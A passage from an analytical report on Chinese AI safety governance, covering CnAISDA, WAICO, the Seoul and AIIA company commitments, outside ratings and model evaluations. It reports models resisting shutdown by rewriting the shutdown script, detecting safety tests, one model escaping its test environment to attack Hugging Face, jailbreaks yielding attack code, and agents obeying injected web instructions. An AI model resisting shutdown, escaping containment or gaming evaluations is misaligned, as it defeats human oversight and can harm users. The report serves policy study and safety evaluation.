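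Alvin Wang Graylin, who also reported from WAIC, describes two opposing views of WAICO, neither of which would make it a safety institute. One is that China wants to set standards and make poorer countries dependent on its technology before the United Nations agrees on anything binding. The other is that WAICO's training and computing programmes would complement similar plans at the United Nations. Graylin thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO will do.

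WAICO has clearly displaced CnAISDA as China's most prominent AI initiative abroad. It has a treaty, a headquarters and member governments, and Xi called its creation a milestone in the history of AI. But of the ten original members of the international AISI network, only Kenya has joined WAICO. CnAISDA therefore remains useful for reaching the other nine, although it is not known to have joined the network itself.

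Chinese officials also represent the country directly, as a vice minister of science and technology did at the AI summit in India in February 2026. The dialogue that Trump and Xi launched in September is a third channel.

| Channel | Who speaks for China | Who is on the other side | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Scientists and heads of research institutes | Foreign AISIs and researchers | Frontier risks, testing and standards |
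| WAICO | The government | Member governments, mostly in developing countries | Skills, technology and access to AI |
| Dialogue with the United States | The government | The American government | AI incidents and misuse by non-state actors |

The dialogue with Washington may narrow CnAISDA's role more than WAICO does, because it covers some of the same dangers and involves the country with the most advanced models. But officials in the dialogue will need people who understand how to test those models, and CnAISDA's members could supply them.

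### A victory or a cheap seat

Singer and colleagues call the creation of CnAISDA "a significant victory" for the Chinese experts who had long warned about catastrophic risks. Yao, Xue and Zeng had signed the earlier statements as individuals, but the association let them speak for China, and a government official confirmed the state's support. They also put red lines and existential risk into its first public document, while France and India were leaving loss of control out of their plans.

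The government gave up very little. It gained a contact point for foreign AISIs without creating an agency or choosing between rival institutions, and no company had to hand over a model. Singer and colleagues think the state supported the institute mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. The institute's website is only in English, which is consistent with this view, since a body that meant to advise Chinese developers would presumably publish in Chinese.

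Both accounts can be true. The scientists probably got official backing partly because their proposal required little from the government and would also be useful to diplomats. But the evidence better supports the second account of what CnAISDA has done inside China. Seventeen months after the launch, its known activities were conferences, an initiative with no enforcement and a renewed set of voluntary pledges. Even the diplomatic benefit has been modest, with China apparently still outside the AISI network.

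Visitors to WAIC in 2026 found that concern about loss of control was largely absent from the priorities of commercial laboratories but growing in some safety institutions. Although CnAISDA costs little, it gives people in those institutions a reason to meet, a way to compare their tests with foreign ones, and some standing with officials. If Beijing later wanted a national testing body, it could build one from CnAISDA's members much faster than from scratch.

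Elmgren and colleagues would see a larger domestic role for CnAISDA as stronger evidence that China's leaders take frontier risks seriously. The clearest step toward such a role would be to let one of its members examine the most capable models before release and to require a regulator to consider the results. Participants at the July 2026 meeting were still discussing what the "positioning and role" of AI safety institutions should be.

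## What have Chinese AI companies promised?

Chinese developers have made two sets of voluntary safety promises. Three of them (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI) have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed the AI Safety Commitments of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). Only the Seoul signatories have promised to hold back a model if they cannot reduce its risks enough. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek have signed only the Chinese commitments, which contain no such promise.

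### The Seoul commitments

In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each signatory agreed to publish a company risk framework, meaning its own rules for measuring severe risks and acting on them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The company first sets thresholds, which are levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable unless reduced. It explains how it chose them and gives specific examples of situations that would cross them. It then assesses its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training, and tracks how close each one is to a threshold. It also describes its safeguards, such as changing how a model behaves or protecting an unreleased model from theft.

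Finally, the company says it may continue developing and deploying a model that reaches a threshold only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. If no safeguards can achieve this, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The IDAIS scientists proposed a similar procedure in Venice four months later, but they wanted regulators to set the thresholds and states to be able to require approval from independent experts. At Seoul, companies agreed to set their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and to decide for themselves whether a model had crossed one. A company could therefore keep its promise by choosing thresholds it never expected to reach. It may also withhold some details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, though it should share them with trusted bodies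 such as its home government.

Another weakness is that the commitments cover only frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A Chinese developer whose best model was some months behind the American leaders could therefore argue that it had nothing to assess.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. Two months earlier, Zhang Peng of Zhipu had signed the IDAIS red lines in Beijing, but it is not known whether this affected the company's decision. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. Nobody has explained publicly why those companies did not sign.

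MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025). The frameworks were due three days later, at the Paris summit. The UK government's list of signatories, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records no additions since then.

### The AIIA commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed AIIA's own commitments. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists them:

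- large technology companies: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group and ByteDance (through its subsidiary Volcano Engine)
- language model start-ups: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- older AI and security companies: SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm and 360
- state telecoms operators: China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary

Concordia AI called this the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken. Two well-known developers, Moonshot and StepFun, have signed neither the Seoul nor the AIIA commitments, as far as the published lists show.

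The 17 companies made six commitments, listed in the first six rows of the table. The last three rows cover points on which the two texts differ most.

| Subject | AIIA, December 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | A named leader and specialist teams | Assigned roles and enough resources |
| Testing | Red-teaming before a model's release or update | Red-teaming by insiders and outsiders for severe and novel threats |
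| Data | Protection against poisoned training data; encryption and access controls for business and user data | No separate commitment |
| Infrastructure | Monitoring, regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and an incident response plan | Cybersecurity and protection of unreleased models against insiders |
| Transparency | Disclosure of safety measures, capabilities, limits and possible risks | The same kinds of disclosure, plus a published company risk framework |
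| Research | Frontier safety, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Societal risks, and better ways to assess and reduce severe risks |
| Open-source models | "Appropriate" safety measures | No separate commitment |
| Limits on risk | "Realistic" baselines that each company sets | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples |
| If a model exceeds the limit | No specific step | No development or deployment unless safeguards bring the risk below the threshold |

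The Chinese commitments are more detailed on data and infrastructure. Much of this detail is ordinary information security, such as encrypting customers' data and testing networks for weaknesses, which companies that don't use AI might also promise. Singer points out that the commitments also deal directly with open-source releases, where Chinese companies are especially strong.

The testing commitment has limited relevance to catastrophic risk. Companies promise to focus their tests of large models on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on how reliably the models perform in industry, education, health care, finance and law. These tests are sensible for a commercial product, but a company could run all of them without finding out whether its model would help someone make a weapon or would resist being shut down.

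The baselines are the closest equivalent to Seoul's thresholds. Each company promises to set "realistic" baselines (in Chinese, ones that fit its actual needs, 符合实际需求). It does not have to publish them, relate them to severe risks or take any particular action when a model fails to meet them.

The Seoul and AIIA commitments would impose different duties if a new model gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon and its developer could not find a safeguard that worked. A Seoul signatory that had set a reasonable threshold for biological risk would have to withhold the model, and perhaps stop developing it. An AIIA signatory would have to test the model before release, though not necessarily for this danger, and tell the public about possible risks. It could then release the model without breaking an explicit promise. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed both sets of commitments,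 so they would still have to withhold it.

Singer suggests that the drafters left out firm limits for economic reasons. Beijing wanted AI to strengthen growth and was trying to show that it would not repeat its pandemic-era crackdown on technology companies. The drafters may also have seen less need for companies to set their own stopping point because Chinese regulators already decide whether a public chatbot may launch, though those regulators do not test for catastrophic risk.

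### Who wrote the Chinese text?

AIIA issued the commitments as industry self-regulation, but CAICT states in a January 2026 report on AI safety governance that it drafted them and released them through AIIA. CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. It is not known how much, if at all, the companies changed the draft before they signed.

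Foreign texts very probably influenced the Chinese commitments. Singer found that the Chinese and Seoul commitments used similar and sometimes identical language, and concluded that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. In both, for example, companies promise to report their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and to build AI that helps with society's greatest problems.

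Most of these close parallels are with one paragraph near the beginning of the Seoul text, which lists good practices that companies were already supposed to follow. From the later part, which contains the commitments on thresholds, CAICT's drafters kept the general ideas of managing risks throughout a model's life and making particular people responsible, but left out the thresholds and the promise to stop.

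They probably left these out deliberately. After the signing, CAICT asked the companies to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, so that it could collect good practices. According to Concordia AI, CAICT's request mentioned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both company risk frameworks of the kind called for in the Seoul text. So within three months of the signing at the latest, CAICT knew how foreign developers set limits on risk, and the Seoul text had been public since May 2024.

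CAICT's 2026 report describes the Chinese and Seoul commitments next to each other without linking them. Singer sees this kind of omission as part of a familiar pattern, in which an idea lasts longer in Chinese policy if people can trace it to Chinese roots. For instance, Beijing announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. A Chinese pledge similarly let companies adopt foreign practices without first signing a foreign document. MiniMax and 01.AI fit this explanation, since they signed the Chinese commitments in December and the Seoul ones about six weeks later, but none of the larger Chinese companies followed them.

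### Was there a second round in July 2025?

CAICT presented a revised text on 26 July 2025 at CnAISDA's session at the World AI Conference. Representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID joined in the release of CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The first five commitments are essentially unchanged.

The drafters made the sixth commitment, on frontier research, both stronger and narrower. In December, companies had promised only to study frontier risks. The new version also commits them to preventing these risks and assessing how people might misuse AI in "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI noted that the drafters did not define these risks and no longer mentioned agents or robots. The drafters also removed the phrase "uncontrollable elements", the only reference to losing control of AI in any of the six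 commitments.

The vagueness about misuse is surprising, given Yu Xiaohui's explicit warning about weapons of mass destruction at the same session.

A new seventh commitment, on international cooperation, includes taking part in global discussions of AI safety, sharing experience of assessing and controlling risks, and teaching the public about AI. The commitments still set no threshold at which a company must hold back a model.

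Accounts differ on what the companies did that day. Elmgren and colleagues described the July text as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". According to another account, it was only a plan for future work, and AIIA had not yet asked any company to sign it. If the first account is right, DeepSeek may have backed away from its promises seven months after making them.

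CAICT's documents give little support to that suspicion. Its July notice contains the whole text but no list of companies. The notice names CnAISDA's members, none of which is a company, as launching the commitments. CAICT said it would next work with the "signatory companies" (签署企业) to carry out the new framework, apparently meaning the companies that had signed the earlier text.

The CAICT report of January 2026 supports this. It reports that 22 companies had signed the December 2024 commitments but mentions no signatories for the July text. It also states that 18 companies disclosed safety practices in July 2025 under six headings, which match the six original commitments rather than the seven new ones.

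Some of the confusion may come from five more companies joining at about the same time. A new website from CAICT and AIIA showed that the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE had joined the original 17. Concordia AI treated these additions as part of the July update, but CAICT counts them under the December text. The total of 22 suggests that none of the original 17, including DeepSeek, had withdrawn.

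The July text is worded as a set of promises, and its drafters call it a code of conduct, so it is more than a plan for future work. It is best read as a revised pledge, issued by a group of research institutions, that no company is known to have signed. DeepSeek's absence would be meaningful only if other companies had signed it.

### Since January 2026

Neither set of commitments is known to have gained new signatories or been revised. However, CAICT moved closer to the Seoul approach in its January 2026 advice to companies, a report recommending that developers decide in advance how much frontier risk they will accept. The report gives the example of OpenAI's framework, which it describes as having four risk levels and allowing only models at the medium level or below to be deployed.

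The authors also took loss of control more seriously than the drafters of the July text had. They described an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, and they summarised the IDAIS statements from Venice and Shanghai. CAICT therefore has a reason to add thresholds to the Chinese commitments and a model for doing so. So far it has only recommended them, and companies have not promised to follow the recommendation.

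The wording of the 2024 commitments could matter more if regulators build on it. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up an earlier self-discipline pledge. According to Singer, their work became the foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If regulators used the 2024 commitments in the same way, they could adopt the existing language on red-teaming, data protection and incident response. They would need another source, perhaps the Seoul commitments, for a rule on when a developer must stop.

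## Have the companies kept their promises?

Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments: Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), MiniMax and 01.AI. None appears to have published the risk framework it promised for February 2025. DeepSeek, which did not sign, published a similar policy in December 2026. The Chinese industry alliance's commitments are harder to break because each company sets its own risk limits and can keep them private. Some developers became more careful about releases in the second half of 2026, but testers have repeatedly found ways around the safeguards on Chinese models.

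### What the companies have disclosed

In July 2025, 18 companies reported to CAICT on how they were carrying out the alliance's commitments. A company could write a full account under all six headings without naming a danger that would make it withhold a model. No outsider is known to have checked the disclosures. They are good evidence that the companies were willing to report to a state think tank, but weaker evidence that they tested their models well.

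The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required companies to publish a safety framework by a fixed date. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. The following month, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide with such frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The American evaluation group METR compares 12 frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include those of Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada, but none from China.

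Z.ai may have part of a framework that it has not made public. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, recorded that Z.ai had a written policy requiring it to tell regulators promptly if tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. Z.ai also reported 20 to 30 full-time technical staff on its safety teams. But the Seoul commitments call for public thresholds, and outsiders have not seen Z.ai's, so they cannot judge it.

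DeepSeek released its AI risk management policy on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The company sorts its unreleased models into three tiers, L1 to L3, with further requirements for the upper two, and has a procedure for approving releases. Sorting models before release is important for a developer that publishes its weights, because it cannot take them back. But DeepSeek can rewrite this internal policy, which is too new for anyone to know whether it would stop a release.

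Companies that signed the alliance's commitments also promised to tell the public about their models' limits and possible risks. The American research firm SemiAnalysis looked for such information on 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine had such a result at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

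Nine results at launch in almost six years is a poor record, although the count is harsh in some ways. It starts years before the commitments, and two of the nine developers, Moonshot and StepFun, never signed them. It probably also includes many small or specialised models that could do little harm, and companies may have run tests they did not publish.

### Outside ratings

The broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The reviewers included Zeng Yi, who signed the first three IDAIS statements, and Stuart Russell, who helped convene the first meeting. The table shows the three Chinese companies beside Anthropic, which came first.

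| Area | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- |

Z.ai and DeepSeek had both received a D in the previous edition, while Alibaba's grade stayed the same. Some companies outside China also did badly. The French developer Mistral came last with 0.33, the American company xAI also failed, and Meta scored worse than Z.ai and Alibaba on current harms.

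The ratings partly measure openness. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so reviewers had less evidence of anything they do in private. Some indicators also cover foreign schemes that Chinese companies have little reason to join, such as reporting to the G7. But neither point explains why all three companies failed on risk assessment, where a company can earn credit just by publishing good tests.

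The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings owed more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own leadership on safety. They called complete deference to government guidance "complete passivity" towards the dangers of very advanced AI. They also criticised the leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, for weakening or dropping pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line. The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model was therefore weakening among the companies that Chinese developers might have copied.

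### Thresholds from a state laboratory

The closest Chinese counterpart to a company risk framework in 2025 came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025 covers seven kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs without human control
- strategic deception and scheming
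- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The framework uses two thresholds to divide models into three zones. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a level of risk that nobody should tolerate.

| Zone | Position of the model | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Deploy it normally and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment |
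| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

These rules would give developers the stopping point that TC260's Framework lacks. In the earlier example, where an unreleased model tries to copy itself to another server, testers would compare the model's ability to replicate with the two lines, and the result would determine whether the developer should add safeguards or suspend work.

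When the laboratory and Concordia AI tested 18 models in 2025, all fell in the green and yellow zones. All stayed in the green zone for cyberattacks, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the tests were closer to American and British ones than earlier Chinese work was, in both methods and choice of risks. In February 2026 the laboratory updated its tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which adds ways to reduce the risks from attackers and from models that get out of control.

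A state laboratory led the writing of the framework, and its work shows that Chinese researchers can write thresholds and test models against them. But none of the companies that signed the pledges has said it will follow the framework, so the work does not help Z.ai, MiniMax or 01.AI meet their own promise.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models in July 2025 and published the full results that November. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the ChinAI newsletter by Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

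When non-experts asked the models for attack code in plain language, they got working code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used advanced tricks to get around their safeguards. When asked to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, they resisted 53.7 per cent of the time, according to Concordia AI.

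All three developers had promised in December 2024 to red-team their models before release. Some of the tested models may be older than that promise, but the results suggest that the developers' testing missed many problems or that they released the models despite knowing about them. CAICT did not name the models behind most of its results, so customers could not use those results to avoid the worst models.

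Working attack code does not always lead to a successful attack. PACEbench, a study by researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other Chinese institutions, tested seven frontier models on more realistic tasks. The models exploited some single weaknesses but did much worse on networks of several machines, and none got past real defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded in 2025 that current models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks. A Chinese developer's decision to delay a model in August 2026 showed that this conclusion had soon become outdated.

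CAICT has also changed what it tests for. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included tests for an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", but its update in early 2025 reported only on hallucination, or invented facts (ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*). Ding at first thought the benchmark was shrinking, but corrected himself after finding the coding tests. In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0, which added a frontier safety category covering deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI. Companies register for CAICT's tests and receive certificates, so a developer that expects a bad result can presumably choose not to register.

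### Concordia AI's monitoring

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares models from 15 developers, some of them American. It gives each model a risk index for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk scores even though they were among the most capable, so the index evidently reflects safeguards as well as dangerous abilities.

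The platform's first report, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, found record risk levels in all four areas. Over a year, the highest index of any model had risen by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biology, 31 per cent for cyberattacks and 17 per cent for chemistry. The cyberattack indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, however, rose early and then fell.

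Concordia AI's report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. AI Safety in China reported that in the July 2026 update, risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI launched a new version of the platform that month, so changes in the tests may account for some of the rise.

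The difference between misuse and loss of control is consistent with what the companies promised. A developer can use its existing methods for blocking illegal content to make a model refuse more requests for malware. It has less experience testing whether an agent will resist shutdown, and the alliance's commitments never required such tests.

### DeepSeek pays for a test

The most detailed public test of a single Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published on 26 November 2026. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it, but agreed the fee in advance and had no right to review or change the findings. Concordia AI tested the model through its API, without access to its internal workings, and compared it with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

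The model was less dangerous than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested. It could help people find and exploit software weaknesses but could not complete an attack on a live target on its own. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help a user troubleshoot laboratory work. Its ability to copy or improve itself was limited.

Its safeguards were much less reassuring. When testers adapted their attacks to get around them, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails, meaning filters and other protections around the model, restored 18 to 47 points. In shutdown tests, the model sometimes rewrote the script that would have stopped it. It did so in 40 per cent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 per cent with them.

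The shutdown figures need some caution because the model often detected that it was being tested. It could therefore have behaved better than it would in real use, or treated the shutdown as part of a game. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by the company Neo Research, which found that Kimi K2.6 and an earlier version of DeepSeek V4 Pro could also detect evaluations.

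The "0813" in the model's name suggests a version from 13 August. If so, the assessment came out more than three months after the model. DeepSeek may have run its own tests earlier, but this assessment probably came too late to affect the release.

### American assessments

Remler (2026) counted only three assessments of Chinese models published by the US Commerce Department by June 2026, each weeks or months after the model's release. Remler's report, *Red Lines*, was written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Remler also reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. An attacker could, for example, hide instructions on a web page to make the agent act against its user.

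The United States and Britain later jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it roughly equal to the most advanced American models of six months earlier, according to the national security site Lawfare. Remler argues that such gaps matter less than what a model can do. A model six months behind can still be good enough to help with a serious attack.

In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the risks were growing and that ordinary evaluations might miss differences in how Chinese models behave. The committee and Remler both treat Chinese AI as a strategic threat to the United States, and Remler includes censorship and economic dependence among the dangers. Their specific measurements are more useful than their general conclusions for judging the companies' safety promises.

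### Holding back a model in 2026

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai said it would use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, and Z.ai published the model's scores on two tests of hacking ability (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

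This is the clearest known case of a Chinese developer delaying a release because of a dangerous capability. The delay gave some defenders a chance to look for weaknesses before attackers had their own copies. But two weeks is a short time to repair software that thousands of organisations use, and Z.ai had fixed the length of the delay before it knew the test results. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before they can use the models best at exploiting security flaws, and have set no date for giving everyone else access.

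That October, AI Safety in China reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department and that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, had put curbs on cyber offence. Moonshot acted even though it had made no promises. The value of ByteDance's department depends largely on whether it can stop a product that the rest of the company wants to launch.

### What open weights do to a promise

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter users' requests, close accounts and fix flaws in the model. If it publishes the weights, it loses these controls over the copies people download.

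In the DeepSeek assessment, guardrails cut shutdown resistance from 40 to 12 per cent. These guardrails are outside the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. A developer should therefore judge an open-weight model by its results without guardrails. By that standard, a company could find a model safe enough to offer through its website but not safe enough to release as open weights.

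Open weights also remove the middle option in the Shanghai framework, the yellow zone, where a developer is supposed to control how a model is deployed. A developer cannot control who uses a public download, so it would have to offer the model only through its own service or wait until the model's built-in safeguards could survive tampering. Similarly, to keep the Seoul promise not to deploy an intolerably risky model, a signatory must decide whether a model is too risky before it publishes the weights.

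CAICT recognises part of this problem. It has warned that KawaiiGPT, a tool for criminals that spread through the open-source site GitHub in September 2025, could be set up in under five minutes. Ding noted that analysts found the tool technically unimpressive. More capable open models would be more worrying. The congressional report found that Chinese open-weight models were already common in the American economy and that much of their use was hard to track. A developer that discovered a serious flaw therefore could not be sure of warning everyone affected.

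There is also a real case for openness. After an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, defenders used GLM-5.2 because an American closed model had refused to help with cyber defence, according to Graylin and colleagues. Defenders can also run open models on their own machines without sending sensitive information to another company. Developers could delay releases for longer than Z.ai did and still preserve most of this benefit.

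Chinese laboratory leaders said at the World AI Conference in July 2026 that the government was not pressing them to close their models. Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to publish their models' weights, since open weights help them win users abroad. A Chinese developer would therefore give up more by promising to restrict a dangerous model than an American company that already keeps its best models closed.

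### Do companies treat safety as a compliance task?

Alvin Wang Graylin left that conference with the impression that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as obeying rules rather than as a research priority of their own. Developers told Graylin they already found the existing rules burdensome. The index reviewers reached a similar view from public documents. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), frontier safety research in China grew from about 36 papers in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, but the research groups are concentrated in universities.

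Chinese rules do not require companies to test for the worst risks, so complying with them is not enough. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan has said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and on timely reports to the government. Such tests may not happen if companies wait for regulators to require them.

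Graylin's impression dates from July 2026, before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, ByteDance set up its department and DeepSeek published its assessment and policy. DeepSeek's behaviour is the hardest to explain as obedience to Chinese rules. No Chinese regulator is known to have required an outside test for catastrophic risks, and DeepSeek allowed Concordia AI to publish unfavourable results. Foreign rules may have influenced the company. Both DeepSeek documents use the term "systemic risk", as does the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and DeepSeek has users in Europe. Even if DeepSeek was mainly preparing for European regulators, it now has a procedure it could apply to every model.

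These changes involve only a few companies over a few months, but they suggest that the leading Chinese laboratories are becoming less passive, particularly on cyberattacks, where a developer can see the danger in its own test results. There is less sign of change on loss of control.

### Do scarce chips limit testing?

Several people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that American chip controls make AI less safe, because a company short of computing power will test its models less thoroughly. Chinese companies are short of computing power, and almost every AI researcher Lawfare's writers met in China complained about it. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Engineers also spend time adapting models to Huawei's chips that they could spend on other work.

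Some safety tests need a lot of computing power, especially those in which agents repeat long tasks many times. A laboratory that has to choose between such tests and training its next model may well choose training. But the people who make this argument also want the controls lifted, and they have offered no figures on tests they had to cancel.

A shortage of chips also doesn't explain most of the missing disclosures. A company needs almost no computing power to publish a threshold, name the person who can stop a release or report the results of tests it has already run. Concordia AI, a small organisation, tested DeepSeek's model in five areas through an ordinary programming interface. Several American developers weakened their promises to pause even though they have far more chips. Better access to chips might lead to more thorough testing in China, but only in companies that had already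 decided to use some computing power for it.

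## Did the scientists' statements cause any of this?

The joint statements very probably shaped the text of CnAISDA's founding initiative, which repeats several of their phrases almost word for word. There is much less evidence that they shaped the Framework, the companies' commitments or the leaders' speeches, and other explanations account for most of what those contain.

Evidence that the scientists influenced policy does not by itself show that their statements did. Xue Lan, for example, could have persuaded an official in a committee meeting even if nobody in the government had read the statements he signed with foreign colleagues.

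### The case for influence

The strongest argument for influence comes from Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people and surveyed hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents for their history of CnAISDA. They trace concern about AI safety to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. In 2023 prominent Chinese experts signed warnings alongside famous foreign colleagues, and China took part in the Bletchley summit. Singer and colleagues argue that these events made AI safety a legitimate subject for Chinese policy, although growth still came first. The group's members then used their government connections to build a Chinese version of the new British and American AI safety institutes.

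No treaty required China to do this. Singer and colleagues conclude that ideas about AI safety can spread between rival political systems if well-placed people adapt them to local conditions and the ideas serve the national interest. Elmgren and colleagues later applied the argument to the companies' commitments and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, calling them cases of "organic diffusion of best practices through locally grown institutions".

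It is plausible that the statements helped make AI safety a respectable subject among officials. An official can easily ignore a warning from a junior researcher, but it is harder to ignore one from Andrew Yao, especially when Hinton and Bengio have signed it too. This kind of influence may leave no trace in later documents, since they need not borrow any of a statement's wording, so the claim is hard to confirm or refute.

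Singer and colleagues have doubts too. They think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and they describe the group's views as a minority position in Chinese AI policy. Interviews are also imperfect evidence here, because people who have promoted an idea for years tend to credit their own efforts when it succeeds.

### Timing

For some of the most striking similarities, the official position came before the scientists' statement. Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control on 18 October 2023, and CHAI published the first IDAIS statement on 31 October.

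The Beijing red lines of March 2024 have a similar problem, because TC260 had already warned providers about deception, self-copying, malware and biological or chemical weapons in a technical document that February. These warnings roughly cover four of the scientists' five red lines, with only power seeking missing. Both groups were probably drawing on the same international research, so a mention of self-replication in a later Chinese text need not come from the Beijing statement.

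TC260 published version 1.0 of the Framework the day after the Venice meeting ended, so only the Oxford and Beijing statements could have influenced it. Version 2.0 came about seven weeks after the Shanghai statement, which was probably too little time for the statement to influence a text with so many contributing organisations.

Five months before version 3.0 came out, the scientists met in London and turned from loss of control to misuse by criminals and terrorists. Version 3.0 expands its treatment of cyberattacks, but it gives weapons no heading among the main risks and adds a passage on models that resist their testers. If the drafters had been following the scientists' latest statement, they would presumably have said more about biological misuse. The new passage is closer to the 2025 Shanghai statement, which also pointed to deception by existing models.

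The timing clearly allows for the Venice statement to have influenced CnAISDA, whose founders presented their initiative five months later. It also allows for the scientists' statements to have influenced the companies' commitments, but those came seven months after the Seoul commitments, which they resemble much more closely.

### Wording

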